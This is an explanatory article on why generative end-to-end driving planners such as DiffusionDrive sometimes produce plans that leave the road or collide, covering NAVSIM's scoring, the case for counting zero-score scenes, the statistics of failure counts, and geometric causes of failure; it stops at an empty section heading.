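# Reducing Catastrophic Planning Failures in Generative End-to-End Driving Models

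## What is a generative end-to-end planner, and how does NAVSIM score its plans?

A generative end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns a self-driving car's sensor data into a short future path for the car by sampling from a learned distribution of paths. Older modular systems use separate programs to detect objects, predict their motion and then search for a path with hand-written rules. An end-to-end planner does all of this in one system, which engineers train as a whole, mostly by imitation, adjusting the network's weights until its paths resemble those in recordings of human driving. The planner is called generative because it samples its paths, using diffusion or flow matching. These methods are best known from image generation, and the planner uses them to turn random noise into a path in the same way that image generators turn it into a picture.

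Most of these plans are sound, but a few percent run off the road or into something, sometimes in scenes that simple rule-based planners handle easily (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026, *DriveSafer*). Researchers have tried to reduce these failures by changing how the models train, steering the sampling, and checking the finished plans. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from one benchmark, NAVSIM, so the details of its scoring matter.

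*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) also fixes the planner's inputs and outputs. The planner receives images from eight cameras, a merged point cloud from five LiDAR sensors (laser range finders), the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. It may also use data from the last 1.5 seconds. It returns a trajectory, which gives the car's intended positions and headings over the next four seconds, usually as eight points half a second apart. Early end-to-end systems produced steering and pedal commands directly, but those transfer poorly between vehicles, and newer systems leave them to a controller that follows the planned path.

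### One scene, several right answers

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead. Half of all drivers wait behind it, and the other half pull three metres to the left and pass. Either choice is fine, but a network trained on squared error to output a single path will make neither. The path that minimizes expected squared error is the average of the drivers' paths, which runs a metre and a half to the left, into the van's rear corner.

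*DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that planners that regress a single path cannot represent the several valid modes of driving. VADv2, an earlier planner, addresses this by scoring a fixed set of 4,096 typical paths against the scene and sampling from them according to the scores, but some scenes need a path outside that set. A generative planner instead learns the distribution of paths itself, so one sample may be "wait" and the next "pass".

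### From noise to a trajectory

Diffusion starts by spoiling good data. Write $\tau^0$ for the path that the human drove in scene $z$ (eight points, so sixteen numbers). The training program mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^i=\sqrt{\bar\alpha^i}\,\tau^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^i}\,\epsilon$$

The index $i$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha^i$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $i$ rises, so almost nothing of the path remains at the highest level. The network receives the noisy path, the noise level and the scene, and learns to predict $\tau^0$. Its prediction $\hat\tau^0$, called the *clean estimate*, is the finished trajectory as estimated from the current noisy state.

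To produce a new plan, the sampler starts from pure noise and works down. A common rule for this is DDIM, which *DiffE2E* (2025), another diffusion planner for driving, favours because it makes generation fast enough for real-time use. At each step the sampler asks the network for a clean estimate, works out how much noise that estimate implies, and mixes the two again at a lower noise level $j$:

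$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{\tau^i-\sqrt{\bar\alpha^i}\,\hat\tau^0}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^i}},\qquad \tau^j=\sqrt{\bar\alpha^j}\,\hat\tau^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^j}\,\hat\epsilon$$

After some number of such steps (often twenty) the noise is gone and a trajectory is left.

Flow matching gets to the same place with less machinery. Time now runs the other way, from noise $x_0$ at $t=0$ to a finished plan $x_1$ at $t=1$. In the standard version, which *Transition Flow Matching* (2026) sets out, a straight line joins the two, $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$, and a point travelling along that line has the constant velocity $x_1-x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity from the point, the time and the scene. The loss, in the conditional form that *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) writes out, is

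$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{t,\,x_0,\,x_1,\,z}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,z)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2$$

Many different lines pass through or near any given point, so the network cannot match them all. What it learns is their average velocity at that point, and a standard theorem shows that following these averages carries the whole cloud of noise onto the distribution of real plans. Sampling therefore means solving the differential equation $dx/dt=v_\theta(x,t,z)$ numerically. The simplest solver, Euler's method, takes small straight steps of length $\Delta$:

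$$x_{t+\Delta}=x_t+\Delta\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t,z)$$

We can also compute a clean estimate here, $x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,z)$, which is the point the plan would reach if the velocity stayed at its current value until the end.

The van makes a workable example. Keep only one number of the plan, the sideways offset after four seconds: 0 m for drivers who wait, 3 m for drivers who pass. For this toy case one can compute the ideal velocity exactly. Starting from a noise value of 0.8 and taking four steps gives:

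| Time $t$ | Current value (m) | Clean estimate (m) | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 2.07 | 1.46 |
| 0.50 | 1.34 | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| 0.75 | 2.13 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 3.00 | | |

The plan passes the van. A start at −0.8 ends at 0, behind it. Same scene and same network, two draws, two acceptable plans.

At $t=0$, however, the noise carries no information about which plan it will become, so the best first clean estimate is the average of all the plans, 1.5 m, the same colliding plan that the regression network produced. A sampler that took only one step would output that plan. Two steps end at 2.75 m, most of the way round. Separating the modes takes several steps, each of which requires a pass through the network, and a car has to replan many times a second.

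### DiffusionDrive

DiffusionDrive, which Liao and colleagues released in late 2024 and presented at a major computer-vision conference in 2025, is one way to reduce that computing time, and later safety work builds on it. It started from Transfuser, a planner that fuses camera and LiDAR data and regresses a single path. Replacing Transfuser's output layers with an ordinary diffusion model raised its NAVSIM score from 84.0 to 84.6 out of 100, but each plan then took twenty denoising steps and 130 milliseconds, and the frame rate fell from 60 to 7 per second.

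Mode collapse was a worse problem. When Liao and colleagues drew twenty noise samples for one scene, the resulting paths nearly coincided. Their diversity score, defined as one minus the average overlap between each path and the union of all the paths, was 11%. Sampling was meant to produce several different futures, and it mostly failed to do so.

DiffusionDrive starts closer to the answer. Liao and colleagues clustered the human paths in the training set into twenty typical ones, the anchors: in effect a small menu, but one that the model may bend. Noise goes onto the anchors instead of onto the human path, and only a little of it, since the schedule stops after 50 of its 1,000 levels. For anchor $a_k$ the noisy start is

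$$\tau_k^i=\sqrt{\bar\alpha^i}\,a_k+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^i}\,\epsilon$$

The network takes all twenty noisy anchors together and returns a denoised path and a confidence score for each. It looks up scene features in the bird's-eye-view map along each candidate path, then uses the list of detected road users, and then predicts the score and a correction to the path. A variant given only a general summary of the scene scored 55.1. Adding only the look-up along the path raised the score to 87.1.

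In training, the anchor nearest to the human's path, number $k^*$, gets the label 1 and the other nineteen get 0. The loss has one term for the shape of the path and one for the choice of anchor:

$$\mathcal L=\big\|\hat\tau_{k^*}-\tau_{\text{human}}\big\|_1+\lambda\,C$$

The first term is the distance between the path denoised from anchor $k^*$ and the path the human drove. $C$ is the binary cross-entropy between the twenty confidence scores and their labels, summed over the anchors. It penalises confidence in the wrong anchor, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. In each scene, the loss corrects the shape of only one of the twenty paths. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), a later modification, attributes the poor paths among the good ones to this incomplete supervision. The loss also has no term for road edges or other vehicles, so the planner learns to avoid them only from the example of human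 drivers who did.

On the road, the planner draws twenty noisy paths around the anchors, denoises them in two steps with the DDIM rule, and outputs the path with the highest confidence score. These scores estimate which anchor would be closest to a human driver's path, so they do not directly measure safety.

This version scored 88.1 with a diversity of 74%. It took 7.6 milliseconds per plan and ran at 45 frames per second on a desktop graphics card. Denoising contributes little to the score, since one step gives 87.9, two give 88.1, and a third adds nothing. The starting point matters more. In *Supplementary Material for DiffusionDrive*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a version trained to start from a single path, extrapolated from the car's current motion, scored only 84.7. The paper calls 88.1 a record, which is true among planners with the same image network, but NAVSIM's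 leaderboard lists 91.3 for Hydra-MDP, the winner of its 2024 challenge. Sural and Rajkumar chose DiffusionDrive as the base for their safety work partly for its speed.

### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM queries the planner once per scene, and the planner gets no new images and cannot correct its plan afterward. A standard controller tracks the planned path and a simple model of vehicle motion moves the simulated car, with ten updates a second for four seconds, which gives 41 states (*FlowR2A*, 2026). Other road users repeat their recorded motion, whatever the simulated car does.

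From the simulated drive the benchmark computes five sub-scores between 0 and 1 and combines them into the PDMS, short for Predictive Driver Model Score. (The name comes from a rule-based planner that uses the same function to rank its own candidate paths.) The NAVSIM paper gives the general form, a product of penalties times a weighted average, with weights 5, 5 and 2. *DriveDPO* (2025), which trains planners on safety preferences, writes the result in one line:

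$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Some collisions don't count as the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary and certain collisions in which it is hit from behind. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any part of the car leaves the mapped road surface. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero.

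Ego progress (EP) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the map and the other traffic. PDM-Closed is itself imperfect, with a score of 89.1 in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026). Time to collision (TTC) starts at 1 and drops to 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit something within a set time by continuing straight at its current speed. Comfort (C) checks acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, against fixed limits.

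If the car makes 80% of the possible progress in a scene and everything else is perfect, the score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. If the car also brushes a static object and no other term changes, NC halves the score to 0.458. If instead one corner of the car crosses the road edge, the score is 0, regardless of the other terms. A time-to-collision failure alone lowers the score to 0.5, and a comfort failure alone lowers it to 0.75.

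On the test set, human drivers get full marks for both gates and for time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. Putting these averages into the formula gives 94.8, which matches the published human score. The same calculation gives 85.4 for DiffusionDrive, below its actual score of 88.1, because the benchmark scores each scene separately and then averages the results. A failed scene tends to do badly on several terms at once, so multiplying the averages counts its losses more than once.

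Sural and Rajkumar define a catastrophic failure as a scene with a PDMS of zero. They list three causes: hitting a moving road user, leaving the drivable area, and departing from the intended direction, for instance by going straight after a command to turn right. The published PDMS formula has no term for direction, so a plan that misses the turn only loses points for progress. It scores zero only if it also leaves the drivable area, hits a road user, or fails progress, time to collision and comfort all at once. The last case is rare because planners score close to 100 on comfort.

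Most recorded driving is uneventful, and a planner that simply holds its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100 on unfiltered data. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed every scene in which that planner scored above 80. They also removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 80, since a low human score often indicates faulty labels. After filtering, the simple planner's score fell to about 21. The remaining scenes form navtrain, with some 103,000 training scenes, and navtest, the standard test set of 12,146 scenes.

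A scene where the human left the road, hit something or failed on time to collision cannot reach the 0.8 cut-off for human driving, so navtest contains none. Whenever a planner scores zero on a navtest scene, a person drove that scene acceptably by the benchmark's own rules. The scenes are probably less independent than their number suggests, though. *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) counts 136 test "scenarios" in navtest, apparently whole recordings, which would mean about ninety scenes from each.

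### The extended score and navhard

Version 1 does not score traffic-light compliance or driving direction, and it always starts the planner from a position that a human driver reached. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes NAVSIM v2, which scores both and also starts the planner from other positions. The v2 score, the EPDMS, has four gates and five weighted terms.

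| Sub-score | Role in PDMS (v1) | Role in EPDMS (v2) |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Gate: 0, ½ or 1 | Gate: 0, ½ or 1 |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | Gate: 0 or 1 | Gate: 0 or 1 |
| Driving-direction compliance (DDC) | None | Gate: 0, ½ or 1 |
| Traffic-light compliance (TLC) | None | Gate: 0 or 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
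| Comfort (C) | Weight 2 | Replaced by HC and EC |
| Lane keeping (LK) | None | Weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | None | Weight 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | None | Weight 2 |

$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

History comfort and extended comfort both measure smoothness, according to *DriveFuture* (2026). The scene with 80% progress and full marks on the other metrics now scores 15/16, or 0.938.

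If the human driver broke a rule in the same scene, a filter sets the planner's sub-score for that rule to 1. This is meant to avoid penalizing the planner for map errors or sensible exceptions, such as crossing briefly into the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also hide real failures where the human drove badly.

The hard test set, navhard, has two stages. Stage one has 450 real observations, and the planner handles each much as in version 1, except that other vehicles now react to the simulated car by a simple car-following rule. Stage two tests how the planner copes from positions where a human would not have been. Cao and colleagues reconstructed the scenes in 3D and rendered 5,462 new camera views in advance, about twelve for each real one. The new starting points are spaced around the spot the human reached after four seconds.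 They are every half metre sideways, up to two metres on either side, and every five metres along the road, within the range that braking or accelerating could reach. The planner produces another four-second plan from each starting point.

Only starting points near the end of the planner's own first plan should count for much. With $\hat x$ for that endpoint and $x^i$ for the $i$-th starting point, the weights and the combined score are

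$$w^i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x^i-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad s=s_1\cdot\frac{\sum_i w^i s_2^i}{\sum_i w^i}$$

*CodeWAM* (2026) reports that the released code sets $\sigma^2$ to 0.1 square metres. At this setting, a starting point half a metre from the endpoint gets 29% of the weight of one at the endpoint, and a starting point a full metre away gets less than 1%. In practice, the second factor therefore depends on only a few of the synthetic views. The code also averages each frame's result with that of the previous frame. Multiplying the two stage averages does not give the final score.

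Multiplying two scores that both contain gates lowers the totals. Latent TransFuser, the camera-only version of Transfuser, scores 83.8 on navtest and 25.1 on navhard. Rendering explains little of this drop. The same planner's score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0 on synthetic copies of the original stage-one views, and shifting the starting positions lowered it to 44.2. On the March 2026 leaderboard, the best sensor-only planner scored 54.5. PDM-Closed, which is given the true map and traffic, scored 56.6. Cao and colleagues compared their scores with longer simulations, but they do not claim that the scores are linked to the performance of real vehicles.

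Many papers, including *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), also report an "EPDMS on navtest", which applies the extended formula in a single stage to the version 1 scenes. These scores are not comparable with navhard results. Cao and colleagues advise against them, partly because small differences in set-up, such as whether the human filter is on, can change the score.

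## Why count failed scenes instead of comparing average scores?

A planner's score on navtest is the mean of 12,146 scene scores, and some of those are zero. Let $f$ be the share of scenes that score zero and $m$ the mean score of all the other scenes. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the average $S$ is

$$S=(1-f)\,m$$

Sural and Rajkumar counted 653 zeros for DiffusionDrive, or 5.4% of the test set. With the published average of 88.1, the formula gives $m=88.1/0.946=93.1$, so DiffusionDrive comes within two points of the human drivers' 94.8 in the scenes it does not fail. If the failed scenes averaged the same score as the others, its overall average would rise to 93.1, which would close three quarters of the gap to the humans.

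Planners with very different failure rates can have the same average score. Suppose planner A fails 5% of scenes and averages 93.0 on the rest, while planner B fails 2% and averages 90.15 on the rest. Both average 88.35 overall. On navtest, A would have about 607 scenes scored zero and B about 243. B has 364 fewer failures but scores 2.85 points lower on average in the scenes it passes. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 12, so B could lose those points by covering 7 percentage points less of the possible distance.

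Something similar happens with real planners. The rule-based PDM-Closed scores 89.1, only one point above DiffusionDrive, but it fails mostly by hitting things, while DiffusionDrive fails mostly by leaving the road. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists drivable-area averages of 99.8 for PDM-Closed and 96.2 for DiffusionDrive. Each scene gets either 0 or 1 on this gate, so these averages correspond to about 24 off-road plans for PDM-Closed and about 460 for DiffusionDrive. On collisions, PDM-Closed averages 94.6 and DiffusionDrive 98.2. A plan that hits a static object loses only half a mark, so PDM-Closed causes a collision in at least 650 scenes and DiffusionDrive in between 220 and 440.

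### What counts as a catastrophic failure

Sural and Rajkumar define a failed scene as one with a PDMS of zero, which is easy to apply. Of DiffusionDrive's 653 failed scenes, 448 fail the drivable-area gate, so the other 205 must have scored zero for another reason.

A wrong direction of travel, the third cause on Sural and Rajkumar's list, cannot explain these zeros by itself, because the published formula has no term for direction. The software does compute a driving-direction sub-score, but it "does not contribute to the PDMS" (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, 2024). *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) also gives it a weight of zero in version 1. The sub-score would not detect a missed turn anyway, since it measures how far the car drives in oncoming traffic within one second. A plan that goes straight past its turn, earns no progress and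 is otherwise clean scores 7/12, or 0.583. Sural and Rajkumar show two wrong-direction plans that scored zero. Unless they changed the scorer, those plans must also have failed a gate, for instance by running off the far side of a junction.

That leaves collisions with road users as the explanation for nearly all of the 205. The published collision average of 98.2 supports this, because it means DiffusionDrive lost about 219 full marks over the whole test set. That is enough for 205 such collisions, with a few marks left over for static objects, so very few of the 448 off-road plans can also have hit a road user. But 448 off-road scenes would give a drivable-area average of 96.3, and the published value is 96.2, so the count may come from a slightly different run.

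The definition leaves out some events that most people would call failures, such as near misses and collisions with traffic cones or other static objects. If another vehicle hits the side of the simulated car, the benchmark counts the collision as the simulated car's fault only if that car is in an intersection or occupies more than one lane.

Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FeaXDrive2*, tested a flow-matching planner on navtest and reported several counts for the same set of plans:

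| What counts as a failure | Scenes out of 12,146 |
|---|---|
| At-fault collision, including with static objects | 123 |
| Any contact, whoever is to blame | 136 |
| Leaving the drivable area | 499 |
| Time-to-collision failure | 504 |
| Less than full marks on collision, drivable area or time to collision | 965 |

This planner must have scored zero in between 499 and 622 scenes, depending on how many of the colliding plans also left the road and how many hit only static objects. The same planner fails in 1% or 8% of scenes, depending on the definition of failure, so failure counts from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

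### Rescued and introduced failures

Even with a fixed definition, two totals do not tell the whole story. Suppose an engineer modifies a planner and the number of zeros falls from 650 to 400. The net gain is 250 scenes. With the results for each scene, the engineer can fill in a table like this one (the numbers are invented):

| | Modified planner passes | Modified planner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
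| **Original passes** | 11,436 | 60 | 11,496 |
| **Original fails** | 310 | 340 | 650 |
| **Total** | 11,746 | 400 | 12,146 |

The modification rescued 310 scenes and introduced 60 new failures. The total number of failures would be the same if it had rescued 250 scenes and introduced none, but then it would have done no harm, at least on this test. Instead, it made about one in 190 previously safe plans fail, and an engineer would want to look at those 60 scenes first. Perhaps the correction that keeps the car off the kerb pushes it towards the next lane.

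The same problem arises whenever someone updates a classifier. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of such items among all $N$ test items:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big(\text{new model wrong on } i,\ \text{old model right on } i\big)$$

In the invented table, the rate is 60/12,146, or 0.5%.

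Published results rarely include the number of failures a method introduces. Sural and Rajkumar write that 313 scenes rose from zero to a positive score under DriveSafer, which is exactly the difference between their two totals of zero-scoring scenes. Either DriveSafer introduced no failures, or they got 313 by subtracting one total from the other. Leng and colleagues do count introduced collisions, and in their experiments a variant with fewer collisions overall introduced more new ones (26 against 3).

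A generative planner's plans depend on random noise, so the same planner will pass some scenes on one run and fail them on the next. If two versions of a planner run with different noise, some failures that appear to be rescued or introduced by the modification will be due to the noise instead. Leng and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all versions of their planner the same initial noise in each scene.

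### How precise the counts are

If the 12,146 scenes were independent, the standard error of DiffusionDrive's failure rate would be

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.054\times0.946}{12{,}146}}\approx0.002$$

This is 0.2 percentage points, or about 25 scenes. A 95% interval would run from roughly 5.0% to 5.8%.

For a comparison between two planners, pairing helps. Both planners face the same scenes, and the scenes that both pass or both fail add almost nothing to the uncertainty of the difference. With $r$ rescued and $q$ introduced failures, the standard error of the net change, in scenes, is

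$$\text{SE}_{\text{net}}=\sqrt{r+q-\frac{(r-q)^2}{n}}$$

For the invented table, this gives 19 scenes, compared with 32 if the two totals are treated as coming from separate test sets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to testing language models, recommends paired errors whenever practical for this reason.

However, the scenes are not independent. The 136 recordings that *DiffusionDriveV2* also counts in navtest supply about 89 scenes each. Many of these show the same street, weather and parked lorry a few seconds apart, and a planner that misreads the lorry once will probably misread it again. Leng and colleagues' data show a clear sign of this. Their original planner touched something in 186 of the scenes they analysed, which came from only 54 recordings. If contacts fell at random across 136 recordings of equal length, we would expect them in about 100.

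A standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives as

$$\text{DE}=1+(\bar m-1)\,\rho$$

Here $\bar m$ is the mean number of scenes per recording and $\rho$ is the correlation between scenes from the same recording. Even a small $\rho$ matters when the groups are this large. At $\rho=0.02$ the standard error of the failure rate grows from 0.2 to 0.34 points, and at 0.05 it reaches 0.48. Guessing $\rho$ is risky because the design effect can vary widely. For nine comparisons of language models on one exam, the same paper reports a median design effect of 1.9 and a maximum of 31.5.

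Anyone who has the result for each scene can avoid the guess. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes out a clustered standard error, which adds the observed similarity within each group to the ordinary error. For failure counts it reduces to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\big(F_c-n_c f\big)^2}$$

$F_c$ is the number of failed scenes in recording $c$, $n_c$ is the number of scenes it contributes, and $f$ is the overall failure rate. Each bracket is the difference between a recording's failures and the number expected for that many scenes. When failures cluster in a few recordings, these differences are large and the error grows. For a paired comparison, $F_c$ becomes the net change in failures in the recording, and $f$ becomes the net change per scene over the whole test set.

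None of this covers the randomness of training, which can be larger. *NAVSIM* reports three training runs of Transfuser that differ only in the random seed. Their average scores were 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. Their drivable-area averages were 91.3, 92.8 and 93.0, which correspond to about 1,060, 870 and 850 off-road scenes. Changing the seed alone changed the number of failures by as much as about 200, so a paper that reports 100 fewer failures after retraining a planner once provides only weak evidence of improvement.

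### Objections to counting zeros

An average score does reflect failed scenes. A zero lowers DiffusionDrive's score for that scene by about 93 points, more than any other kind of mistake. But small gains elsewhere can offset that loss. Driving one percentage point further in about 220 safe scenes makes up for one scene in which the car hits a pedestrian. Nobody chose this trade-off with pedestrians in mind; the weights come from PDM-Closed and a 2023 planning competition. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that other ways of combining the sub-scores may be necessary in future.

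Readers cannot recover the count from the published averages either; they need the results for each scene. *S2Planner* (2026) explicitly warns against applying the PDMS formula to averaged columns. For DiffusionDrive, the columns only place the number of zeros between about 460 and 680, because they do not show how many plans fail both gates or how many collisions involve static objects.

A count of zero scores would be a poor target on its own. A planner that brakes to a halt in every scene would be useless, but it would almost never score zero, because it stays on the road and the benchmark does not blame a stationary car for a collision. The average score does reflect this failure, since a car that makes no progress can score at most 0.583 in most scenes. Leng and colleagues publish the mean distance driven and the share of plans that end in a stop alongside their collision counts, so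 readers can easily see whether a planner avoids collisions by standing still.

A more serious complaint is that a plan scores zero whether it crosses a kerb by a few centimetres or hits a pedestrian. The drivable-area gate doesn't measure how far the car leaves the drivable area, so DiffusionDrive's 448 off-road plans mix clipped corners with drives along the pavement, in unknown proportions. The average score uses the same gate and has the same defect, so the complaint doesn't favour it over counting failures. The defect is a reason to report failures by cause, and ideally also by how far the car went off the road.

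Bench2Drive, a benchmark that tests whole routes in a simulator, penalizes collisions according to what the car hits. Its driving score falls by 50% for hitting a pedestrian, 40% for a vehicle and 35% for anything else, according to *Supplementary Materials for SafeDrive*. Bench2Drive also reports a separate success rate, the share of routes that a planner completes in time without any infraction.

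The sharp pass/fail line also works in the planner's favour, because a plan that clears the kerb by a centimetre passes in full. Leng and colleagues rescored their original planner's paths using a vehicle 18 centimetres wider and a metre and a half longer than the minivan they normally use. As a result, 471 more scenes failed the drivable-area gate, and contacts with other objects rose by 86%. The number of failures therefore depends on both the planner and the vehicle outline, but the comparison between planners still holds as long as everyone uses the same outline.

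Finally, some failures may come from errors in the map or the labels. In the unfiltered training and validation recordings, even the human drivers passed the drivable-area gate in only 97.0% of scenes. Dauner and colleagues attribute many of the low human scores to misplaced boxes around other objects and to an outline that makes the recording car too large. On navtest, the filter on human scores removes the worst cases, so every remaining scene has at least one path that passes on the map as drawn.

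The filter checks only the path that the human took, though. If a planner swings wide through a paved lay-by that the map omits, it gets a zero for a good plan, and nobody has measured how often this happens on navtest. Comparing planners scene by scene removes part of the problem, since two planners that take the same path get the same false zero. It does not help when only one of them can use the benchmark's own map, because that planner can stay inside a wrongly drawn line and get credit for preventing a failure where there was never any danger.

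## How does a generative planner come to leave the road or hit something?

DiffusionDrive's plans leave the road in 448 navtest scenes, even though every human driver in navtest stayed on the mapped road and the model learned by copying similar drivers. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some supported by experiments, others by simple geometry, and a few only asserted in a paper's introduction.

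### Imitation treats both sides of the path alike

Suppose a human driver passed a kerb with 20 cm to spare. If the planner's path lies 30 cm further from the kerb, the car clears it by 50 cm and passes the drivable-area gate. If the path lies 30 cm nearer, the body crosses the kerb by 10 cm and the score is zero. DiffusionDrive's loss measures only the distance to the human's path, so training penalizes both errors equally.

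This matters because every planner makes some error. As a toy case, let the sideways error follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15 cm, and let the clearance $c$ on the human's path be 25 cm. The share of plans that cross the kerb is

$$P(\text{cross})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{c}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{25}{15}\right)\approx 4.8\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Aiming 10 cm further from the kerb would reduce this to about 1%. But the loss would count those 10 cm as an extra error, so training pulls the planner back to the riskier line.

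Real margins can be even thinner. In *DriveTTO*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for better plans around those that existing planners propose. In one stopping scene, the high-scoring region was only 30 cm wide, and moving the requested endpoint 5 cm sideways dropped the PDMS from 100 to 0. They chose this scene as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common such margins are.

Some evidence suggests that a plan's closeness to the human's path is a poor guide to safety. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) analyses a planner called VaVAM in HUGSIM, a simulator in which the planner keeps driving from wherever its earlier plans have taken it. The median distance between the plan and the human's path was 1.2 m in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in completed episodes. This doesn't mean that copying people more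 closely causes crashes, because crowded scenes are often slow, and slow driving produces short plans that have less room to stray.

The same paper's correction method provides a better test. It changed the average distance to the human route by only centimetres, and for UniAD, another planner, that distance slightly increased. Changes this small would barely affect an imitation loss, but they raised closed-loop scores by 16.5 points for VaVAM and 9.5 for UniAD.

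### Small errors in direction grow with distance

A plan that points 2 degrees off course is $40\sin 2^\circ=1.4$ m to the side after 40 m, the distance a car covers in four seconds at 36 km/h. Sural and Rajkumar point out that a four-second plan can cover 100 m at highway speed. Over that distance, the same error puts the plan 3.5 m to the side, about the width of a lane. The sideways offset from an error in curvature grows with the square of the distance. On a straight road, a plan that bends with a radius of one kilometre is 20 cm off after 20 m and 80 cm off after 40 m.

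NAVSIM's score includes all of this growth because its controller follows the plan for four seconds without new images. A real car would replan long before then, so it would follow only the first part of each plan.

The geometry is certain, but it doesn't establish that planners fail this way. DiffusionDrive predicts all eight points together, so an error in the first point need not carry through to the last. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* also tests whether the car's outline, placed at each predicted point, overlaps another road user. The overlaps were concentrated at the intermediate points. If growing error were the main cause of collisions, we would expect most of them near the end of the plan. The test did not cover kerbs, so it doesn't show how much growing error contributes to off-road plans.

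### The plan describes a point, but the body has to fit

A trajectory gives the position and heading of a single reference point on the car. For Leng and colleagues this is the centre of the rear axle. The front of their minivan lies $L_f=4.05$ m ahead of that point, and the body is $W=2.30$ m wide. If the axle is exactly where it should be but the heading is off by an angle $\psi$, a front corner moves sideways by

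$$\Delta=L_f\sin\psi-\frac W2\,(1-\cos\psi)$$

At 5 degrees this gives 35 cm, so a plan with no position error can still put a corner of the car over a kerb that should have been 30 cm away.

A car needs extra room to turn even when its heading is right. When the rear axle follows a circle of radius $R$, the outer front corner follows a circle of radius $\sqrt{(R+W/2)^2+L_f^2}$, where $W$ is the car's width and $L_f$ is the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. With $R=8$ m, the front corner is 10.0 m from the centre of the turn, while the outer side of the car at the rear axle is 9.15 m from it. A planned path can therefore keep the rear axle well inside the road while the front corner crosses the edge.

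Leng and colleagues measured how much the vehicle's body affects the results. They scored their original planner's plans for all 12,146 navtest scenes with three different vehicle outlines, keeping the simulated motion of the rear axle the same. A contact here means that the outline touches an obstacle, regardless of fault. The scene counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Vehicle | Width (m) | Length (m) | Contact rate | Scenes with contact |
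|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.08 | 4.34 | 1.029% | 125 |
| Minivan | 2.30 | 5.18 | 1.597% | 194 |
| Large | 2.47 | 6.70 | 2.972% | 361 |

The same paths produce nearly three times as many contacts with the large body as with the small one, but most of the additional failures involve no contact. When the large body replaces the minivan, 471 more scenes fail the drivable-area gate. Of these, 462 involve no contact, so a test for collisions alone would miss nearly all of the new road departures. Of the 366 new time-to-collision failures, 309 also involve no contact. In the 8-metre turn, the large vehicle's front corner runs 39 cm further out than the minivan's, and only about 8 cm of that comes from the extra width.

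The small outline fits entirely inside the minivan's, so whatever the small car touches, the minivan touches too, and 125 of the minivan's 194 contacts would also have happened in a much smaller car. The other 69, about a third, depend on the outer part of the body, and a misjudged corner is a plausible cause of those. The planner also learned from human paths that already left room for the car that recorded them. Changing the outline shows how thin the planner's margins are, which matters especially for using it in a larger vehicle, but it does not show that the planner fails to account for its usual size.

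Margins were this thin in about 7% of the training scenes (5,994 of 85,109), which were safe with the minivan but failed with the large body. Leng and colleagues also trained one variant that looks up camera features at the corners of the body and another that looks them up along the centre of the path. The corner variant caused 126 at-fault collisions on navtest and the centre variant caused 137. That supports the explanation, but retraining a planner with a new random seed could plausibly produce a gap of 11 scenes.

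### An unlucky draw, or the wrong choice

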